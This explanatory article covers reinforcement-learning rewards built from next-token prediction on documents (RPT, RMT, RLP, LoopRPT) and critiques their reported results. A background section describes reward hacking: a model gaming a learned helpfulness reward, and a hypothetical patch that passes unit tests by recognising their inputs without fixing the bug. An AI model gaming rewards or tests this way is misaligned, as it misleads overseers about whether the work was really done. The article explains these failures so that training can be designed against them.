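# Next-token prediction on held-out text as a reinforcement-learning reward for reasoning

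## Background: how reasoning models are rewarded, and how rewards are gamed

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward usually comes from a program that checks answers, which limits training to tasks whose answers a program can check. In 2025 several research groups proposed taking the reward from ordinary documents. In their proposals, the model reads the beginning of a document, writes some reasoning, predicts how the text continues, and earns a reward if the prediction fits the real continuation.

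There is an enormous amount of ordinary text, and some of the groups add that using existing text leaves little room for cheating. Judging either point requires some understanding of how next-token prediction, reinforcement learning and reward gaming work.

### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the standard pretraining task, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), one of the proposals, illustrates this with a sentence that begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues with "size". If a model that has read the first five words gives "size" a probability of 0.25, the rest is spread over "and", "magnitude" and thousands of other tokens. The model's loss at that position is minus the natural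 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, which here is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make "size" more probable there. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and zero at a probability of 1.

Over a whole document the model's training maximises the sum

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The average loss has a name of its own, cross-entropy. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, define it for two distributions over the next token, the real one $p$ and the model's $q$, as the average of $-\log q(x)$ when $x$ comes from $p$. On real prose it never reaches zero. Different writers would continue "Electric force grows with charge" differently, and the best a model can do is match the spread.

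Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes next-token prediction loss on held-out text as the usual measure of a pretrained model. Held-out text here means text that the model did not train on, since a memorised passage would make the model look better than it is. The 2025 proposals use "held out" in a weaker sense. They score a prediction against the real continuation, or target, which is hidden from the model while it writes. The model may well have seen the target in earlier training, and the basic design does not guarantee unseen text, that is, text in none of the model's earlier training data.

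### Thoughts, policies and reinforcement

In ordinary next-token prediction, a model gives its probabilities immediately. A reasoning model first writes a thought, a chain of reasoning text that may run to thousands of tokens, and then answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without any guidance on how to reason. R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question, with the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. It earned reward only for a correct answer and for keeping to this format. During training, its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its thoughts grew steadily longer.

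The technical word for the model in such training is the policy: the model as a source of thoughts and predictions. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so one prompt yields many different responses. Nobody has a correct thought for it to imitate, and this rules out simply raising the probability of the right tokens as pretraining does. Policy-gradient training gets round the lack by working with the model's own attempts. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, write the core of the objective in a form close to this:

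$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o_1$ to $o_G$ are the responses that the policy $\pi_\theta$ wrote to it, and $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, which measures how much better it did than the others. The update makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It does not distinguish good reasoning steps from bad ones within a response, so muddled reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is reinforced as much as sound reasoning. Working versions also limit the size of each update, and many penalise drift from an earlier copy of the model.

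The group-relative advantage of a response is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. For example, if a model writes four responses to a prompt and only the first and last are correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the advantages are 2/3, −2/3, −2/3, 2/3.

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |
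| B | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| C | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| D | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues get the same numbers, +2/3 and −2/3, by subtracting the average of all four rewards, 0.5, and multiplying the result by 4/3. DeepSeek's version also subtracts 0.5 but then divides by the group's standard deviation, also 0.5, which gives +1 and −1. The two versions differ in scale but push the model in the same direction. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the basic method, applying it to groups of eight programs that either pass or fail their tests.

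If a group's rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1/3, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Compute is therefore wasted on questions the model always answers correctly or always answers incorrectly, and *Golden Goose* (2026) counts a training example as "effective" only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. The same problem will matter for text, where many tokens are either obvious or unguessable.

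### Two sources of reward, and how each goes wrong

One established source of reward is a learned model of human preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second neural network learns from the comparisons to score any response. DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs to train such a network to score helpfulness, with an earlier DeepSeek model making the comparisons instead of people. That model compared each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner.

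The other source is a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a reference or runs tests on it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training on rewards from a verifier. For math problems, DeepSeek's verifier compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on test cases.

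Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. DeepSeek saw this when training with its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising as training went on, while the trained model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. Codeforces does not measure helpfulness, so forgetting could explain some of the decline. DeepSeek attributes it to biases in the reward model, so it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage and did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. In August 2024, in remarks quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already described the learned reward as "just a vibe check", a stand-in for what looks good to people, and said that a model trained against it for too long learns to game it.

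Verifiers are more robust, but a model can still pass their checks without solving the task. Some of DeepSeek's programming tasks ask the model to fix a bug in real software and use unit tests, small programs that each test one behaviour, to check the result. In a hypothetical case where the tests try a faulty function on only three inputs, a patch that recognises those inputs and returns the expected outputs would pass every test without fixing the bug. DeepSeek clearly took weak tests seriously. For contest problems, it had a model write candidate tests, discarded those that known-correct programs failed, and then selected tests that caught known-incorrect programs. Guessing can also earn reward. On multiple-choice questions with four to eight options, a random guess gets full marks between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

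### Few checkable questions, a great deal of text

The 2025 proposals set out to address the short supply of tasks that verifiers can check. DeepSeek-R1's training used about 80,000 checkable prompts: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Pretraining, by comparison, uses trillions of tokens. The prompts left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine, and writing was even harder to check than proofs. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the work, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is difficult to build, and they call scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

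The shortage of questions with verified answers continued into 2026. *DE-Venus* (2026), a framework for training with fewer verified answers, still describes the need for them as a "fundamental data bottleneck", and *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) notes that specialised fields often have raw documents but no accompanying questions. One response is to create questions from existing text. *Golden Goose* removes a passage from a text and asks the model to choose the missing passage from several candidates. This method produced about 700,000 tasks and, in mathematics, programming and science, over 450,000 more "effective" tasks than its authors had before.

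The groups behind the 2025 proposals wanted to derive the reward from the document itself instead of manufacturing questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, also wanted to use more computation on existing text, because computing power is growing faster than the stock of good text. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) anticipated the idea in *Quiet-STaR*. They argued that reasoning is implicit in almost all writing, for instance in the steps that a proof leaves out, and that curated question sets will only ever cover part of it.

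Jack Morris's essay *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* (10 July 2025) is the plainest statement of the hope that next-token prediction can serve as a reward for reasoning. The amount of computation in the title is roughly what Morris reports for the training of Grok 3, a large model of that year. Reinforcement learning then ran for a few hundred or a few thousand steps, against millions in pretraining, and the obvious way to scale it was to build more sets of tasks, each with its own verifier. Morris, who had spent the preceding months on reinforcement-learning research at Meta, found this messy and proposed going back to web text. Morris argues that web-scale text is the only data that has reliably made models more capable, that today's models have not exhausted it, and that mathematics and programming are popular training grounds only because they are easy to check. The central claim is that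 "Next-token prediction is verifiable". In Morris's view, confirming that a model produced the right next tokens is in spirit the same as confirming that it solved a problem.

This scheme still needs reinforcement learning because documents contain the continuation but not the reasoning that would lead to it. Morris acknowledges that the rest is unsettled. The reward might be a point for each correct token, a measure of similarity between strings, or a bonus for being confidently right. Some tokens are trivial to predict and others can't be predicted with any amount of reasoning, so their groups would be all ones or all zeros and, by the arithmetic above, the model would learn nothing from them. The essay reports no experiment. Morris was also disappointed by *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, published the month before, because Dong and colleagues had fine-tuned one model on one small mathematics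 collection and called it pretraining. His criticism of the scale is fair, since they used 4,428 competition problems and started from a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Morris took the result as a reason to keep working on the idea.

The essay gives too little weight to two difficulties. First, pretraining gets a signal from every token of a document in parallel, whereas a thousand-token thought may receive only one reward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. To make up for that, a model has to learn much more from thoughts than from raw text. Second, Zelikman and colleagues concede that in principle thoughts add nothing for a model that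 already predicts text perfectly. The case for thoughts is that real models predict imperfectly and that breaking a hard prediction into steps helps.

The other difficulty is the word "right". The answer to a mathematics problem is right whoever writes it down. "Electric force grows with charge and falls with distance" is as true as the sentence that Dong and colleagues took from their example, yet a model that predicts "and" where the author wrote "size" has missed. A document records what one person wrote, and a reward built on it is a reward for anticipating that person. How often this coincides with good reasoning depends a good deal on how one scores the prediction, and here the proposals part ways:

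- **March 2024:** Quiet-STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues, the forerunner, rewards thoughts that make the following text more probable.
- **June 2025:** RPT (Reinforcement Pre-Training), by Dong and colleagues, rewards an exact match with the real next token.
- **September 2025:** RLPT (Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data), by Li and colleagues at Tencent, has a second model judge whether a predicted sentence means the same as the real one.
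- **September 2025:** RMT (Reinforcement Mid-Training), by Tian and colleagues, keeps the exact match and adds a budget for the length of thoughts.
- **October 2025:** RLP (Reinforcement Learning Pre-training), by Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia, rewards the gain in the real token's log-probability that a thought brings.
- **December 2025:** PretrainZero, by Xing, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PretrainZero*, has the model choose which words of a Wikipedia passage to hide and then recover them.

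## Rewarding an exact match with the real next token

The strictest way to score a prediction is an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the prediction equals the start of the real continuation and 0 otherwise. A good synonym therefore scores 0, the same as nonsense. Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which Dong and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research, Peking University and Tsinghua University, uses this reward almost unchanged, so it is a good test of how much a model can learn from exact matching.

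### One training step

RPT cuts a document at some token and gives the policy the text before the cut, along with an instruction to reason step by step about the most probable next token and put its answer in a box. The policy then generates eight responses, each up to 8,192 tokens long and containing a thought and a boxed prediction. A program compares the contents of the last box after the thought with the text after the cut.

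The thoughts are mostly about how documents are written and formatted. In one published example, the text is a lesson on the magnitude of vectors that breaks off after "go over some". Very little of the trained model's thought concerns vectors. It lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible next words and mentions that teaching material tends to give steps or examples after the formulas. It also covers the Markdown headers, whether a new section begins here, and whether a space comes before the next word.

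The program compares bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, because a boxed prediction may cover several tokens or form a string that isn't a single token in the model's vocabulary. Dong and colleagues call the rule a prefix-matching reward. For the $i$-th response at position $t$ it is

$$r_t^i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \bar{y}_t^i=\bar{x}_{\ge t}[1:l] \text{ and } l\in\mathcal{L}_{gt}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

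Here $\bar{y}_t^i$ is the prediction in bytes, $l$ is its length, and $\bar{x}_{\ge t}[1:l]$ is the first $l$ bytes of the real continuation. The set $\mathcal{L}_{gt}$ contains the lengths at which a token of the real continuation ends. A prediction therefore has to match the document byte for byte and end where a real token ends.

If the earlier sentence about electric force is cut after "charge", the real continuation is " size and decreases". A typical tokeniser stores each word together with the space before it, so the three tokens are 5, 4 and 10 bytes long. The permitted lengths are the running totals, 5, 9 and 19.

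| Boxed prediction | Length in bytes | Same bytes as the document? | Ends where a token ends? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " size" | 5 | yes | yes | 1 |
| " magnitude" | 10 | no | no | 0 |
| " si" | 3 | yes | no | 0 |

The prediction " size and" would also earn 1, the same as " size" alone, so the reward gives the model no incentive to predict past the next token. The prediction "size", without the leading space, would earn 0, and the instruction includes a warning about this. *MMRPT* (2025) uses a similar prefix rule for hidden words in text that accompanies images.

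The last step is to update the model. If three of the eight responses end in " size" and the other five don't, the three each get a group-relative advantage of 5/7 and the five each get −3/7. Dong and colleagues ran 1,000 such updates with 256 cut points in each, or about two million responses in total. They used no penalty for drifting from the original model.

### Choosing the tokens

Since the model learns nothing from a token that all eight responses get right, Dong and colleagues filtered the positions by entropy, a measure of how undecided a model is:

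$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain, 0.69 when it is evenly split between two tokens and 1.39 when it is evenly split among four. They computed it with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, over that model's sixteen likeliest next tokens, and dropped the positions that fell below a threshold.

The filter removes obvious tokens, but it can't remove unguessable ones. For example, a choice between "size" and "magnitude" has high entropy, but reasoning can't determine which word the writer preferred. From step 500, Dong and colleagues added dynamic sampling, which skips prompts whose responses all earn the same reward. This should exclude some of the unguessable tokens, but only after the model has generated responses for them. Hatamizadeh and colleagues object that the filter makes training depend on a second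 model and restricts the reward to the positions that model selects.

The documents were the 4,428 competition problems and solutions in Omni-MATH, which draws on the wiki and forum of the Art of Problem Solving, a competition mathematics website. Dong and colleagues held out 200 samples for testing. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model whose earlier training data may have included any of those samples.

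They also tried three other rewards:

- A first-token reward looks only at the first token of the prediction and ignores the rest.
- A dense reward gives 1 for a correct token and, for a wrong one, the probability that the model itself assigned to that token.
- A conditional version uses the dense reward only when at least one response in the group is right.

All three did about as well as prefix matching, according to Dong and colleagues, who give no figures. The dense reward is odd because it gives a wrong guess more reward if the model thought that guess likely, so it partly rewards a thought for ending at the guess the model would have made without it. This reward does no harm, which is a first hint about what training on exact matches mainly accomplishes.

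### Recovering direct prediction, and going beyond it

Dong and colleagues tested next-token accuracy on the 200 samples at three levels of difficulty. Positions are "easy" if the starting model's entropy is above 0.5, "medium" if it is above 1.0 and "hard" if it is above 1.5. The accuracies look low because the model is uncertain even at the easy positions. When the starting model predicts directly, its prediction is the token it gives the highest probability.

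| Next-token accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Starting model, thinking first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After RPT, thinking first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |
| *Gain that recovers direct prediction (points)* | 38.29 | 27.80 | 19.02 |
| *Gain beyond direct prediction (points)* | 3.51 | 4.10 | 3.32 |

On easy tokens, RPT raises accuracy to 45%, from 3% for the starting model when it thinks before predicting. The starting model already reaches 42% when it predicts without thinking. Depending on the difficulty level, 85% to 92% of the gain only restores ability that the model lost when it had to think aloud first, and the remaining gain is three or four percentage points.

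The collapse in the second row is partly due to the task, because R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had learned to solve problems, and guessing how a half-finished solution continues is different. The wording of the instruction also contributed. Dong and colleagues tried seven wordings, and accuracy before any training ranged from 3.0% to 6.0%. With eight attempts per position, the share of positions with at least one correct attempt ranged from 8.5% to 19.0%. They used the first wording for the main experiment and left better ones to future work. If the training positions resembled those test positions, the model learned nothing from at least four in five groups in the early steps, because all eight responses failed.

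Some simple calculus shows why recovery should come first. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that if the model skips the thought and answers immediately, this kind of training becomes analogous to standard pretraining. Suppose the model gives the real token a probability $p$ and samples its answer directly. Its expected reward is then $p$, and the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, is

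$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\,\nabla_\theta \ln p$$

Pretraining follows $\nabla_\theta \ln p$. At any one position, the exact-match gradient points the same way but is weaker by a factor of $p$, so it has a quarter of the strength where $p$ is 0.25. The reward therefore holds no information about the document that the pretraining loss lacks. Anything new has to come through the thought, so the three or four extra points are the figure to look at.

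Those points may come from better thinking, or they may come from practice on similar texts. The RPT model had trained on thousands of Omni-MATH texts and, as far as anyone reports, the starting model had not. Competition solutions share notation and phrasing, and a model that learns these will predict the next solution better whether or not it thinks. Dong and colleagues do not report two measurements that would help distinguish these explanations: the accuracy of a model trained on the same texts with the ordinary next-token loss, and the accuracy of the RPT model when it predicts directly.

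They do offer two other kinds of evidence. They measured accuracy at six points between 100 and 1,200 training steps and fitted the curve

$$P(C)=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}+P^*$$

where $C$ is the computation spent and $P^*$ is the accuracy that the curve approaches in the long run. The fit is close at all three levels. Accuracy evidently was still rising with more training, but a curve with three free parameters will fit six steadily rising points without much difficulty, and it is thin ground for a forecast.

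They also counted keywords in 200 thoughts from the RPT model and 200 from the starting model. Words they associate with forming hypotheses, such as "probably" and "something like", were 161.8% more common in the RPT model's thoughts, and words of deduction were 26.2% more common. However, the RPT model was predicting tokens while the starting model was solving problems. Guessing the next word of a text leads to frequent use of words like "probably" even without RPT training, so the count can't separate the effect of the training from that of the task.

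### Results outside the training text

A better test is whether training a model to predict tokens helps it answer unrelated questions. Dong and colleagues tested their models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, without further training for either. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Accuracy (%) | SuperGPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
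| 14B starting model, answering directly | 32.0 | 48.4 |
| 32B model of the same family, answering directly | 37.2 | 56.5 |
| 14B starting model, thinking first | 36.1 | 68.9 |
| 14B model after RPT, thinking first | 39.0 | 71.1 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where both models think. RPT adds 2.9 points on SuperGPQA and 2.2 on MMLU-Pro.

Dong and colleagues put more emphasis on the larger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but they misstate RPT's lead over it. They report that RPT beats it by 7 points on SuperGPQA and about 22 on MMLU-Pro. The margins in their own results are 1.8 and 14.6. The figures of 7 and 22 are RPT's margins over the 14B model answering directly. Even the correct margins compare a model that thinks before answering with one that doesn't. With thinking but no RPT, the 14B model already beats the 32B model answering directly by 12.4 points on MMLU-Pro.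 Dong and colleagues give no score for the 32B model with thinking.

A gain of two or three points from predicting tokens in mathematics texts is interesting if it holds up, and it doesn't come from mathematics questions alone. On MMLU-Pro, scores rose from 86.0% to 91.5% in mathematics, from 65.5% to 72.0% in business and from 70.0% to 74.0% in health, but fell from 81.5% to 78.5% in economics. The subject scores all fall on whole or half points, which suggests about 200 questions per subject and a sampling error of around three points on each score, so the change in any single subject is weak evidence.

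In all these results, RPT started from a model that could already reason. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that this leaves it unclear whether RPT would help a base model, meaning one fresh from pretraining, and Dong and colleagues list the same gap among their limitations. Hatamizadeh and colleagues then ran RPT on a base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to compare it with their own method. After RPT on Omni-MATH, the model averaged 41.69% on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with roughly 35% before RPT, based on averages elsewhere in their paper. In a second run, on different data and with far fewer rewarded tokens for RPT, it averaged 35.68%, hardly an improvement. These runs suggest that RPT can help a base model but needs many rewarded tokens to do so, though they deserve some caution because they come from researchers with a competing method.

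### Adding the ordinary loss back in

Reinforcement Mid-Training (RMT) keeps the exact-match reward but changes most of the rest of the method. Tian and colleagues call it mid-training because they place this kind of training between pretraining and the final stages, and they think RPT belongs there too, given its starting model. They criticize RPT for producing thoughts that are too long, giving the model hard tokens from the start of training, and discarding the easy tokens, which make up most of any text.

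For the first complaint they introduced a thinking budget that shrinks during training:

$$B_t=\max\!\left(B_{\min},\ \lfloor B_0\,\gamma^{\,t/T}\rfloor\right)$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. With the paper's settings, $B_0=800$ and $\gamma=0.2$, the budget is 800 tokens at the start, 357 halfway through and 160 at the end. The model is instructed to use exactly that many tokens, and it earns a length reward that is highest when the thought matches the budget and falls linearly on both sides. With a budget of 400 tokens, a thought of 200 or 600 tokens earns half the maximum, and one of 800 or more earns nothing. The total reward is a weighted average of this length reward and the exact-match reward.

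To address the second complaint, Tian and colleagues sort tokens by entropy into easy, medium and hard. For the first 30% of training, they use a fixed mix that emphasizes easy and medium tokens. They then shift the mix gradually towards hard tokens until the 70% mark and keep it fixed after that.

Their answer to the third complaint is the least exotic of the changes and, as it turns out, the most important. On every token that reinforcement learning doesn't use, the model trains with the ordinary next-token loss:

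$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda L_{\text{NTP}},\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

They trained with ten passes over 4,051 Omni-MATH texts and tested on 200 others. When they reran RPT, its accuracy averaged 35.85% over the three levels. Qwen3-14B, a newer model of the same size, scored 35.84% with no extra training and no reasoning before its predictions.

How much RPT helped in the rerun depends on the starting model, which Tian and colleagues do not name. If it was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which averaged 31.13% when predicting directly, RPT added 4.7 points, about the gain Dong and colleagues had found. If it was Qwen3-14B, RPT added one hundredth of a point. Either way, the newer Qwen3-14B did almost as well without RPT as the rerun's model did with it.

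RMT did far better than RPT, and its responses were shorter, averaging 188 tokens with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 186 with Qwen3-14B, compared with 872 for RPT. Tian and colleagues then removed one component at a time.

| Average next-token accuracy (%) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, predicting directly | 31.13 | 35.84 |
| No further training, thinking first | 3.09 | 6.02 |
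| RMT | 46.87 | 59.12 |
| RMT without easy-to-hard sampling | 43.22 | 47.83 |
| RMT without the thinking budget | 40.24 | 48.68 |
| RMT without the next-token loss | 33.84 | 42.40 |

The ordinary next-token loss contributes more to RMT's results than any other part of the method. Without it, the version built on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B falls from 46.87% to 33.84%, slightly below the RPT rerun and only 2.7 points above direct prediction with the same model. With Qwen3-14B, the remaining advantage over direct prediction is larger, at 6.6 points, but the loss still accounts for 16.7 of the 23.3 points that RMT gains. Most of RMT's improvement therefore depends on the standard pretraining objective, applied to tokens that receive no reward.

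The most likely explanation is again familiarity with the texts. Ten passes over competition solutions with the ordinary loss should teach a model a lot about how such solutions continue. Tian and colleagues give an example that fits this explanation. The problem is to find the probability that one of six students must pass another to leave a row of seats. The answer starts with the probability p that nobody has to, and breaks off after "is the", where the real next word is "probability". RPT's response goes through "number", "case", "reciprocal" and other candidates over 1,376 tokens and ends with "same". RMT's response reaches the right word in 165 tokens, based on the context being about probability. This is a sensible guess about a somewhat clumsy sentence, and it involves no mathematics.

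These results don't show that the thoughts contribute nothing, because Tian and colleagues ran no version with the next-token loss alone and don't report how well the RMT models predict when they skip the thought. The loss and the reward may also depend on each other, since a model that has learned the texts better makes more correct guesses to reinforce. The test was probably small, as several scores appear to come from low counts (76.92% is 10 out of 13, or 20 out of 26, and 60.87% is 14 out of 23). With 50 tokens at a level, the sampling error would be about seven points. The drop of 13 to 17 points without the next-token loss is probably real, but the order of the other two components could easily be due to chance.

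### Models that reason in hidden states

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, ran the missing control on a different kind of model, the looped language model Ouro, in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. A looped model passes its hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token, through the same layers several times instead of writing out a thought. Here it made up to four passes and could stop early if fewer were enough. They also tested an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, and found the familiar collapse. Its accuracy on easy tokens fell from 47.49% when it predicted directly to 10.70% when it thought first.

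LoopRPT takes over RPT's task, its Omni-MATH texts and its focus on high-entropy tokens, but not the exact match. After each pass $k$ through the layers, the reward is

$$R(k)=\ln p_\theta^{(k)}(x_t)-\ln p_{\bar\theta}^{(t_{\text{ref}})}(x_t)-\lambda_t\,(k-t_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the model's log-probability for the real token after pass $k$. The second is the same quantity for a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model, at the pass $t_{\text{ref}}$ where the teacher stops. The last term penalizes extra passes, and $\lambda_t$ is between 0.02 and 0.03. If the teacher stops after three passes with a probability of 0.25 for the real token and the model reaches 0.5 after two, the reward is about 0.69 for the better prediction plus 0.02 or 0.03 for using one fewer pass. Since the passes involve no random choice of words, Tang and colleagues add random noise to the hidden states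 to get eight different attempts. When they removed the teacher, the model learned to stop too early and its accuracy collapsed.

The 2.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard tokens rose from 34.35% to 37.24%, and its average number of passes fell from 3.51 to 2.28. A control model trained on the same data for the same number of steps with the plain next-token loss reached 35.21%, so ordinary training accounts for a little under a third of the gain. At 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy rose by less than one point, from 33.91% to 34.82%, and the control reached 34.29%.

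This is better evidence than either RPT or RMT provides that such an objective can add something to plain training on the same text. It is harder to credit reinforcement learning with the difference, because LoopRPT's objective also includes a next-token loss, weighted towards the passes that earn the most reward. The reinforcement-learning part mainly trains the model to decide when to stop. In separate tests on the smaller model, Tang and colleagues removed each part of the objective. Without the reinforcement-learning term and the penalty for drifting from the teacher, accuracy on hard tokens was 34.17%. Without the weighted next-token loss and a term that keeps the stopping decision varied, it was 33.75%, slightly lower than before any training.

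## Rewarding a thought for making the real token more probable

With an exact-match reward, a thought that makes the right token much more likely still gets no reward if the guess after it is wrong. Reinforcement Learning Pre-training (RLP), which Hatamizadeh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, removes the guess. The policy writes a thought, and its information-gain reward is the log-probability of the real next token given the thought, minus that token's log-probability without the thought. These rewards rarely tie, so the policy can learn from almost every group of thoughts, even at positions where every exact-match attempt would fail.

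### Scoring and reinforcing a thought

In RLP, the policy receives the beginning of a document and a prompt to think briefly about what should come next, then continue in the same style. The policy writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each. Hatamizadeh and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about how plants, algae and bacteria make food, where the real next token is "sunlight". In the example thought, the policy writes that the process relies on energy from the sun, so "sunlight" probably comes next.

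Two models then score the real token. The policy reads the text followed by the thought and gives "sunlight" a probability. A slowly updated copy of the policy reads the text alone and gives a probability of its own. The reward for a thought $c$ at position $t$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which equals the difference between their logarithms:

$$r(c)=\ln\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)}{\bar p_\phi(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

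where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x_t$ the real next token, $p_\theta$ the policy and $\bar p_\phi$ the copy. If "sunlight" has a probability of 0.2 without the thought and 0.5 with it, the reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.2, or about 0.92 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). A thought that pushed the probability down to 0.1 would earn −0.69.

Because of the logarithm, a rise from 0.002 to 0.005 also earns a reward of 0.92, although it barely changes the chance of an exact match. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested how much this matters for long written answers. Training on the plain probability of the reference answer failed because the chance of reproducing a long answer word for word is close to zero. Training on its log-probability did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

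The copy starts out identical to the policy. After each training step, its parameters move a thousandth of the way towards the policy's:

$$\phi\leftarrow 0.999\,\phi+0.001\,\theta$$

The copy is therefore an average of past versions of the policy and changes very slowly. Several experiments ran for only 200 steps, and at the end of those runs the starting parameters still made up 82% of the copy.

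The last step turns the 16 rewards into group-relative advantages and makes the tokens of each thought more or less likely. RLP treats the reward as a fixed number and does not train the policy to predict "sunlight" itself. This is a real restriction. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the full gradient for a log-probability reward, which in the notation used here is

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})+\nabla\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\big]$$

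The first term makes useful thoughts more likely. The second, which RLP leaves out, raises the probability of the real token after a given thought, much as ordinary pretraining would. RLP also has no separate next-token loss, although the paper's introduction mentions alternating with ordinary training. In Reinforcement Mid-Training, the ordinary next-token loss produced most of the improvement, but RLP's gains can't come from such a loss. RLP's policy uses the same parameters to think and to predict, so training its thoughts may still change its predictions indirectly.

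Hatamizadeh and colleagues call the reward dense because one can compute it at every position of a document. But in their experiments they computed it at only one randomly chosen token per document, so a run of 200 steps with 512 documents per step used 170 million tokens of text but only 102,400 targets.

### What the reward measures on average

A thought can be lucky with a single target, so the more interesting quantity is its expected reward over all the ways the text might really have continued. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that this equals the reduction in cross-entropy:

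$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p^*}[r(c)]=\mathrm{CE}(p^*,\bar p_\phi)-\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p_\theta(\cdot\mid c))$$

Here $p^*$ is the real distribution over next tokens. The result follows because the average of $\log q(x)$ over real tokens is, by definition, minus the cross-entropy of $q$. Suppose 60% of writers would continue with "sunlight" and 40% with "light".

| Next token | Share of writers | Probability without the thought | Probability with the thought | Reward |
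|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sunlight" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.92 |
| "light" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.29 |

The expected reward is 0.6 × 0.92 − 0.4 × 0.29, or 0.43. The cross-entropy falls by the same amount, from 1.33 to 0.90.

This rule penalizes overconfidence. If the thought instead pushed "sunlight" to 0.98 and left "light" at 0.01, the reward would be 1.59 nats in 60% of cases and −3.69 in the rest, for an average of −0.52. The expected reward is highest when the model's probabilities match how often each word actually occurs. Under an exact-match reward, the best strategy is to guess "sunlight" every time. Rewarding accurate probabilities is a clear advantage of RLP's design for text, where several continuations are often reasonable.

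The identity assumes that the policy writes its thought without access to the target, an assumption discussed in a later section. It also compares the current policy with a thought to an older copy without one, so part of a positive reward may reflect that the policy has become better at predicting this kind of text, with or without a thought. Scoring the current policy both with and without the thought would measure more cleanly what the thought adds.

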